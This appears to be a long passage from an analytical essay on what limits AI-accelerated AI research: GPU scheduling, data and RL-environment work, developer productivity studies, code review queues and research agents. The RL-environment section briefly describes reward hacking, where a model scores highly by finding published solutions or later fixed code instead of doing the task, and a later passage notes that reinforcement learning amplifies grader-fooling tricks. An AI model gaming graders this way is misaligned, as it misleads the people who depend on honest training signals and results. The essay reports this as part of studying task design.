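### Waiting for processors

On the newer of the two Shanghai clusters, base training made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs were short and needed few GPUs, yet they waited longer than any other type. On older clusters, bigger jobs had usually waited longest. In Shanghai, staff reserved most of the GPUs for base training and submitted evaluation jobs in large, low-priority batches to run on the remaining GPUs.

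This reflected a choice of priorities more than a shortage of processors. Doubling the GPU time for evaluation would have taken less than 1% of the cluster from other work and let developers learn sooner whether a run was going well. Base training still tends to get priority. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long base training will take, leaves out queueing time because it assumes such jobs have high priority.

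The evaluation jobs also wasted some of their GPU time. In one programming test, loading the model and preparing the questions took 29.5% of the time, and running the programs the model had written, which needs no GPU, took another 19.0%. The lab wrote software that loads the model once per machine and moves the scoring to CPUs. A batch of 63 tests then finished 1.3 times faster on one machine and 1.8 times faster on four. An AI agent could plausibly find such improvements.

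AI can also help order the job queue. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to guide the scheduler, with a delay of less than 20 seconds when few requests arrive at once. Better ordering helps if urgent jobs are stuck behind less important ones or if processors stand idle, but on a full cluster, moving one job forward delays another.

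### One experiment from code to result

Suppose an experiment needs two days of coding, one day in the queue and four days of running. If AI makes the coding instant, the cycle falls from seven days to five. A researcher whose experiments each depend on the last result can then complete 73 a year instead of 52. The table adds the other improvements one at a time. The last two rows use the 1.3-fold gain from the 504-GPU cluster and the theoretical limit for MegaScale.

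| | Coding | Queue | Run | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Instant coding | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Instant coding, no queue | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The same, with training code 1.3 times faster | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| The same, with training code 1.8 times faster | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Instant coding may also make the queue longer. Suppose the cluster can run 12 of these experiments at once and so finishes three a day, while researchers submit 2.5 a day. If AI lets them submit four a day, the backlog grows by one a day. After a month, 30 experiments are waiting, and a new one waits ten days to start. Its cycle then takes 14 days, twice as long as before AI.

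A sensible lab would prevent this by making researchers choose among their ideas before using the cluster. The gain from AI would then depend on how much better choices could make up for scarce processors.

### Smaller and shorter runs

Researchers could also make their experiments smaller. If a run can answer the question in one day instead of four, the cycle with instant coding falls to two days, which is 3.5 times faster than before AI. This only works if the small run gives the same answer as a large one would, which requires both the software and the model's quality to behave the same way at both sizes.

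Software that works in small tests often runs into problems at full scale. The 504-GPU cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. As the run grew from 16 machines to 60, training speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second until engineers changed how the work was divided. At one point, the run took more than eight hours to start because processes were competing for access to the data. Wan and colleagues likewise report that settings tuned in small tests are often not the best at full scale, and that small tests can miss errors in new code. Engineers have to debug such problems on the full cluster, where every attempt ties up all the processors.

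While building a small open model, Hugging Face's team ran into loss spikes and a subtle bug in the code that divides a model's calculations among GPUs, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). A blog post on the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, reports that the team had to restart an 11-trillion-token run after 1 trillion tokens. Faster thinking could help a team catch more of these bugs before a run starts, but some will only show up once the run is under way.

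The evidence on model quality is more mixed. Ettinger and colleagues needed specially built tests before they could rely on small models, and Meta kept changing Llama 3's data during the large run. It added mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text, and cut back on data it had since identified as lower quality. Earlier experiments had evidently not settled which data to use, although some of the changes may reflect new data or priorities. The training settings were more reliable. Meta saw few sudden jumps in the prediction error and never had to intervene to correct a failing run.

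For some questions, a lab can start from a checkpoint to shorten an experiment without shrinking the model, as NVIDIA did with its legal texts. In the Olmo project, training the 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens took about a day and a half on 512 GPUs, including the time to combine and test the results of two such runs. A test of that length can compare data sources for the later phases of training, but not model designs, because each design needs its own run from the beginning.

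Another option is to combine several experiments in one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, with a different change for each experiment. The changes did not appear to make training unstable. Combining experiments saves a lot of compute, but this run took 15 days on eight GPUs, and experiments that depend on the end of training have to wait for the whole run. The method also works only for changes that do not interfere with each other.

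A cautious lab would probably use small runs to choose candidates and a larger run to confirm the best. In the example, a day in the queue, a one-day trial, another day in the queue and a four-day confirmation take seven days, as long as the original cycle. The lab could try ten ideas in that time instead of one, if it had enough processors to run the ten trials at once. The trials and the confirmation would together use 3.5 times as much compute as the original experiment. Small runs therefore answer part of the objection, but they improve the quality of the lab's ideas more than they shorten the time it takes to confirm one.

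### Processors and power

More processors would shorten the runs that remain. The first phase of base training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 on 1,024. It would have taken about 40 days on 1,024 GPUs throughout, and at least 20 on 2,048. Developers with fewer processors available wait much longer. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports training times of 36 days for a 2-billion-parameter model and 49 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and an expected time of about 215 days for a 40-billion-parameter model.

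New chips don't always work at full speed when they arrive. On the 504-GPU cluster, engineers had to deal with training software that did not yet support NVIDIA's new B200 GPUs. The Salamandra team used a cluster that was not yet in regular service, which made faulty GPUs and maintenance stops more likely. AI could help adapt the software, but staff still have to install, test and replace the hardware.

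Power and cooling set further limits. During the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs could start or stop work at the same moment, which changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts and strained the grid. Meta expected this to get harder with larger models. GPU speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. At a laboratory in Shanghai, very efficient code for training small models kept the GPUs so busy that the server room warmed by about 5°C and some GPUs overheated and failed. Failures fell sharply after the laboratory improved its cooling.

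## Data work: ablations, spending and human labour

Before a large run can start, the data stage has to produce the training text and the examples and practice tasks for post-training. Software already does most of the text preparation, but people, often outside the lab, still spend many hours on the practice tasks.

### From web pages to practice tasks

Most training text comes from the web. An AI agent can write and maintain the software that follows links, saves pages and strips out menus and advertisements, but it cannot make publishers sell their archives or people write more web pages. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress past 2028.

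Filtering of training text has become more automatic. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares text collections from different years. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens in all. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole web and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, as measured by tests that people still choose.

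Removing duplicates takes even less human time. Software can find near-copies without comparing every pair of pages by reducing each page to a few short fingerprints and looking for matches. Engineers only have to choose how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Choosing how to mix sources is slower, because nobody can tell from the text alone how much code or mathematics a model needs. An agent can propose mixes and launch trials to test them, but the trials use experimental compute, as they did for Ettinger and colleagues.

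Some training text comes from other models, such as the summaries of court cases in NVIDIA's legal data. Models can also write mathematics problems with solutions, or rewrite a muddled explanation clearly. Producing this synthetic data takes inference compute but little human time, unless someone has to check it.

Labs pay experts for what their models cannot yet provide. Doctors, programmers and people with doctorates write questions and show how they reach the answers, or judge which of two answers is better. AI can help with the drafting, but a lab gains little by paying an expert to pass on a language model's answer. For *State of RL envs*, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build reinforcement-learning environments. One researcher mentioned the problem of making sure that contractors do the work themselves. A startup founder said that finding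 experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is.

Environments take the most work to build. Each one imitates a setting, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or Airbnb's website, and defines what the model can do there. A task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the result. The grader runs tests if the task is to fix a bug, or checks the answer if the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

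Labs have outsourced much of the work of copying websites because it is slow, rote software work, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. Coding agents have produced uneven results so far, though they should be well suited to the task. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many people let AI write buggy copies that are useless for training. Some labs have partnered with the companies behind the original products, which know them best, as Anthropic has with Benchling for biology software. Other companies are less willing. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

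Someone then has to make sure that a model cannot reward hack, meaning get a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, the model might search for a published solution or look at a later version of the repository in which the bug is already fixed. Models have become less prone to cheating over the past year, but the people Barber and Denain spoke to still named resistance to cheating as the most important mark of a good task. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task.

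Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because the model learns by comparing its attempts and learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, a rate that software can measure. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the lab may need a person to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

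### Data or algorithms

Researchers usually count any improvement that extra compute does not explain as "algorithmic progress". Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this progress comes from better data.

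Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one kind of exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

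The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more compute for a model of a given size. Millidge said he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence. He proposed an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. Researchers would train model designs from 2022 and 2025 on each year's data, using the same compute each time. He would have bet heavily that the data mattered more than the design.

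The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is close to this proposal. It combined one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The gain from newer data is the compute needed to reach a given score with the old data, divided by the compute needed to reach the same score with the new data.

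| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved per year | Compute saved over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data, same model recipe | 1.51-fold | 12-fold |
| Newer model recipe, same data | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | About 15-fold |

Data clearly mattered more in this test. If the two gains were independent, they should multiply to a compute saving of about 44-fold, but the combined saving was only about 15-fold. The article describes them as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, though, they seem to overlap a good deal, so a lab that already had the best data would gain less from a better recipe than the table suggests. Noise may explain part of the gap, since some of the figures depend on extrapolation.

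The models were also tiny. The largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the computation in a 10^25 run. Filtering helps small models a lot because they have little room for poor text. A large model can absorb more text of any quality, and a strict filter may leave so little that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Model recipes may matter more at large scale, because many improvements in model design keep big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that tests on small models hardly measure.

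MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that provide evidence that algorithms contribute to progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example. A modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. On this reading, a few algorithms became more valuable as labs bought more processors. One of the two most important was a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. It led labs to train smaller models on more text, so even this algorithmic gain increased the demand for data.

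Epoch AI finds neither explanation complete. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, but the study extrapolated its results to 10^23 and did not test better data. As for the other explanation, some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

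The two sets of results can both be right, since one measured gains from data in small models and the other extrapolated gains from algorithms to large ones. Some algorithms also let a model learn more from the same text, which has much the same effect as adding text. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind and that data is therefore unlikely to become a bottleneck.

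None of this shows how long data work takes. If better filters produced most of the past gains, faster research could speed up that part of the data stage considerably. Ryan Greenblatt made this point about the ablation, noting that automated researchers could try different datasets and see which gave the best model. But there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of web pages. The ablation did not test synthetic data or new material from experts, on which labs now spend much of their effort.

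### What labs spend on data

Outsiders can see only parts of the labs' data budgets. Scale AI, a contractor that supplied data to all the large labs before Meta absorbed most of it, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. Its competitor Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. Epoch AI puts data-related costs, including environments, in the billions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

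Compute costs far more than environments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments evenly over the year, the half-year cost would be about 8% of that $5.93 billion. The compute bill is growing quickly, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

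Labs apparently cannot buy as much good data as they want, so a small data bill is weak evidence against data being the binding constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was holding back the company's revenue. People who sell environments have an interest in describing good ones as scarce, but researchers at labs described the same difficulty. If they are right, the limit is the number of people who can supervise and check the work, and a larger budget would raise that number only slowly.

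The prices also give labs a reason to care about task quality. Interviewees mostly put the cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A website copy costs about $20,000, or perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. A $200 task therefore costs $2,600 in total, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If every $2,000 task works, the $200 tasks are a better buy only if more than about 59% of them work. That break-even point would be higher if it included the harm a faulty task can do to the model.

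### Training on a model's own work

A lab would need fewer people if models could write their own training data. Models can learn a great deal from other models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. However, that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT did not surpass BERT. NVIDIA's legal data, which included synthetic summaries, also helped its model, but the test did not separate the effect of the summaries from that of the other legal texts.

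To surpass the models it already has, a lab needs a way to tell good output from bad. In mathematics and coding, a program can often do this. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program selects the successful ones, and the model learns from them. The coding model that AI agents supervised in the AutoRL project improved this way.

Without a reliable check, the model also learns from its mistakes as if they were correct. The table shows how many accepted examples would be wrong under different graders, assuming each grader accepts every correct answer.

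| Attempts that are correct | No grader | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Grader accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% wrong | 19% wrong | 2% wrong |
| 3% | 97% wrong | 76% wrong | 24% wrong |

A grader that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. This is a problem for labs because a model can learn the most from tasks it can only just do. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. If a trick fools the grader, the model is rewarded and uses the trick more often, so the share of bad examples grows during training.

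Synthetic text can also lose information without containing any mistakes. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new documents, in which each fact appears on average as often as before. By chance, about 37% of such rare facts will not appear, and a model trained only on the new documents cannot learn them. After five rounds, about 73% will have disappeared. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. A lab can easily prevent the loss in this example by keeping the original documents in the mix. Catching wrong answers is harder, because it requires a person or system that can identify the right ones.

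### Fields without automatic scores

Programs cannot check everything, even in software. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who noted that many solutions may pass the same tests, though some make better engineering decisions. A lab can have a language model grade such work against a list of criteria. This is fast, but the grader may miss the same problems as the model it is grading, and people have to find out where it goes wrong.

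In other fields, feedback has to come from the physical world. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where agents can quickly test whether a change helps, with biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. If a laboratory experiment takes a month and each one depends on the last, a model gets at most 12 results a year from that line of work, however fast it runs. Demonstrations by human experts can't always replace this feedback. Chan and colleagues expect that people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to an AI that is better than they are.

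Slow fields would matter less if training on mathematics and code improved everything else. Some of it carries over, but one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make and don't transfer as well to other abilities. In the ablation on Patel's website, the Pile, a collection with 22 sources including medical papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which specialised documents did little to help with. The models were very small and may transfer knowledge between fields less well than large ones, so the result is only modest evidence that each field needs its own data.

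The money that labs spend on experts led Millidge to expect advanced AI somewhat later than before. He argued that a model that needs carefully made examples for each new skill still lacks something essential about learning. Having experts cover every human skill one at a time would be slow and extremely expensive, and he thought it unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

A lab that mainly wants to speed up its own research needs AI with a narrower set of skills, and it can score many of them automatically, for example by checking whether new training code runs faster or whether a small model reaches a lower prediction error. Data work is therefore less likely to hold back AI's ability to write and optimise research code than its ability to practise medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that AI could improve rapidly in the narrow abilities useful for AI research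 without equal progress in the rest of the economy.

Choosing what to research is harder to score. Sometimes only a large run can show whether a new training method works, and a lab completes too few large runs to give a model much practice. The lab's records of past experiments could provide more examples, since they show which ideas worked. But most of those experiments were small, and the records contain no results for ideas researchers decided not to try.

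## Trials and field data from software teams: code review and release

Software companies record every change to their code, including who wrote it, who reviewed it and how long it waited. Their programmers have used AI tools since 2022, but people still review and release much of the code. These records are therefore the best evidence from outside AI labs of what happens when one stage of work speeds up and the next does not.

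### Trials of coding speed

Early trials measured only how fast people wrote code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which a random group of the 4,867 developers received an assistant that suggests code as they type. That group completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut completion time by about 21%, with a wide range of uncertainty.

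METR found the opposite for developers who already knew their code well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%, which is a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed-up.

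Those tools date from the first half of 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For ten developers from the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

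METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raised the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, but only with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

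METR is therefore changing the design. It is considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more developers might then refuse to take part.

A better trial of this kind would still miss much of the review stage. Becker and colleagues counted the hours an author spent on a change, including corrections after review, but not the reviewer's hours or the days a finished change spent waiting.

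### How a review queue grows

Suppose a team's reviewers can check μ changes a day and λ changes arrive. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random times and some reviews take much longer than others. The mean time from submission to approval is then

1/(μ − λ) days.

The table shows a team that can review ten changes a day.

| Changes arriving per day (λ) | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean time to approval | Mean number waiting or in review |
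|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Code review delays start to grow well before reviewers reach full capacity, because reviewers cannot use quiet hours to review code that has not been written yet. The busier they are on average, the fewer quiet hours they have to clear the backlog after a rush.

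Faster coding can therefore make each change take longer overall. If five changes arrive for review each day, and each takes one day to write and 0.2 days to get through review, the total is 1.2 days from start to approval. If AI makes writing 1.8 times as fast and nine changes arrive each day, writing takes 0.56 days and review takes one day, for a total of 1.56 days. The team finishes 1.8 times as many changes, but each takes 0.36 days longer. Amdahl's law does not account for this delay because it treats the time spent in the slow stage as fixed.

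Under the same formula, extra reviewers look like a good investment. The team can restore the old waiting time of 0.2 days by raising its capacity from 10 to 14, a 40% increase to handle 80% more code. In practice, few teams would let a backlog grow forever. Authors would stop submitting changes, or reviewers would start to skim.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the shared codebase. The company put no limits on the use of AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024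 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes months in which an engineer produced nothing, rose 2.31-fold.

AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Estimates of the average effect after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lower ones could be due to chance.

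Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. In the queue model, a team that started out receiving five changes a day and could review ten would now receive 15.5 and could review 15, so its backlog would grow without limit. The company avoided this by changing how it reviewed code.

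| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's written comments rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month. AI seems to have done little to help people review code carefully, so the amount of careful review depended mainly on the number of reviewers.

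Waiting times also suggest a bottleneck. At the peak in 2025, one merged pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure later fell, mostly because fewer requests went through careful review. Among requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak and more than about 73 in 2026.

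The company is probably close to a best case for AI coding, since it had generous budgets and many new projects. A company with older code might have gained less and put less strain on its reviewers. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created in 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be chance.

### From code to releases

Merged code may still be far from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measures later steps for more than 100,000 developers, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. The researchers matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

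The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request often contains several. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return finished code.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
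| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Excluding autonomous agents, AI raised commits by about 140%, far more than the 30% rise in releases. The figure usually cited for coding activity is 180%, but it includes autonomous agents and the releases figure does not, so comparing the two somewhat overstates the gap.

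Part of the remaining gap may come from counting releases without measuring how much each one improves the software. The release figures also cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and 30 weeks may be too short for a large project to reach its users.

The gains in commits are averages of each developer's percentage change, so people who had done little before count as much as full-time programmers. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The 62% figure is probably a better guide to an AI lab. Some of the increase may also reflect people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits several months later, although Docker itself may have helped them.

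Demirer, Musolff and Yang used the autocomplete results to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their model, each step from lines of code to releases combines the output of the previous step with human effort in a CES function. The best fit had a σ of 0.25 and a weight of 0.25 on human effort. With these values, the earlier formula for staff who cannot change stage gives a limit of 1/0.25^(0.25/0.75), or 1.59, so even unlimited code could raise the output of the next step by only 59%. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, which suggests that they also help with later steps.

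This estimate of σ is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from fitting two parameters to five results for one generation of tools and assumes that people do not shift their effort between steps. It also depends heavily on line counts. Autocomplete raised lines by 228% but files by only 51%, and if AI uses more lines to do the same thing, the smaller increase in files is not evidence of human bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reply that programmers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, but a programmer in a hurry may well accept code that is longer than it needs to be.

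App store data show how much finished software is released. Apple's store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps declined for years, then recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. These figures cover whole markets and do not compare developers with and without AI, so causes other than AI may have contributed to the trends.

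Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many. A lab that uses a new model for its own research doesn't need to find users for it, so the download figures are less relevant to self-improvement than the figures on review.

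At the business software company, gains grew as developers used AI more, but He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that output among the first people to adopt Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and they mainly credit better models. If they are right, reviewers could receive far more code within weeks of a new model's release, before their company has time to hire or train anyone.

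### Ways round the queue

Companies can ease the pressure by moving people to later stages. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommended smaller coding teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software. At the company He and colleagues studied, some staff seem to have moved towards coding instead. Managers produced 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, the largest increase of any group, which added to the reviewers' load.

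An AI reviewer can shorten human review by catching mistakes before a person looks at the code, or it can replace the human reviewer. The company did some of both, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer to deal with its review bottleneck.

Another option is lighter review for low-risk changes. If 20 changes a day arrive at a team that can review ten, and 60% can safely skip human review, each of the other eight gets through review in half a day on average. Deciding which changes are safe is difficult, because a one-line edit to a number format in a training program can do more damage than a thousand lines of new charting code.

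Larger batches help only if reviewing changes together saves work. Suppose 12 changes a day arrive at the same team and authors combine them in pairs. If a pair takes 1.5 times as long to review as a single change, the team can review 6.7 pairs a day and the mean time to approval is 1.5 days. If a pair takes twice as long, the team can review only five of the six pairs that arrive each day, and the backlog keeps growing. A fault in one change also delays approval of the other change in the pair.

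He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as the company moved to automated and lighter review and its pull requests got larger. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than busy repairing mistakes.

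This is weak evidence that the new system catches as many faults as the old one. Unnoticed faults do not lead to reversals or fixes, and damage to a codebase can take years to cause serious problems. The three changes also happened together, so the data cannot show which of them was safe. He and colleagues also did not test how many bugs the AI reviewers caught compared with people.

The number of faults that get through can also grow while the rate per change stays stable. If a company merges three times as much code, the rate must fall by two-thirds to keep that number the same. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, although total output per developer rose faster.

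### Product software and research code

An AI lab's shared code resembles a large software product. Many people depend on the programs that prepare data and train models, and a mistake can spoil weeks of computation. Faster coding is likely to put pressure on the lab's reviewers, as it did at the business software company. AI may also help less where the code is old and complicated, as METR's first trial and the company's older repositories suggest.

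Much research code needs no release, and often nobody but its author has to read it. A researcher may write a script to compare two data filters, run it once and never open it again. Writing such code faster can lead directly to more experiments, until the experiments have to wait for processors. None of these studies measured this kind of code, so the 30% rise in releases is a poor guide to how much faster a lab can run experiments.

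Skipping code review creates a different risk in research than in products. Users complain when a product breaks, but a research script that scores the wrong column of a table may still produce a believable result. If AI agents write hundreds of research scripts, people cannot read them all, and they may not need to, because most of the results will lead nowhere. A lab could wait until it has chosen a result to act on, then have someone check the code and repeat the experiment before starting a 47-day training run that depends on the result.

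## Experiments with AI agents that do research

At the software companies, people still decided what to build. Self-improving AI would need agents that also propose ideas, test them, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Several groups have handed all these steps to agents. The agents did very well when software could score each attempt within minutes or hours, and much worse when they had to judge the quality of their own work.

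### Problems with an automatic score

Claude Mythos Preview achieved the 52-fold speed-up of a small training program mentioned earlier. Anthropic fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the model can time each version and find out at once whether a change helped. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence of progress between models than of faster training in a lab.

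Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem instead of a program to speed up. In this project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The weak model might label which of two chatbot replies is better, for example, and get many of the labels wrong. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers:

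(student's result − weak teacher's result) / (result after training on correct answers − weak teacher's result).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for compute and model use. If the researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study, their labour cost $16,800, which is close to what the agents cost.

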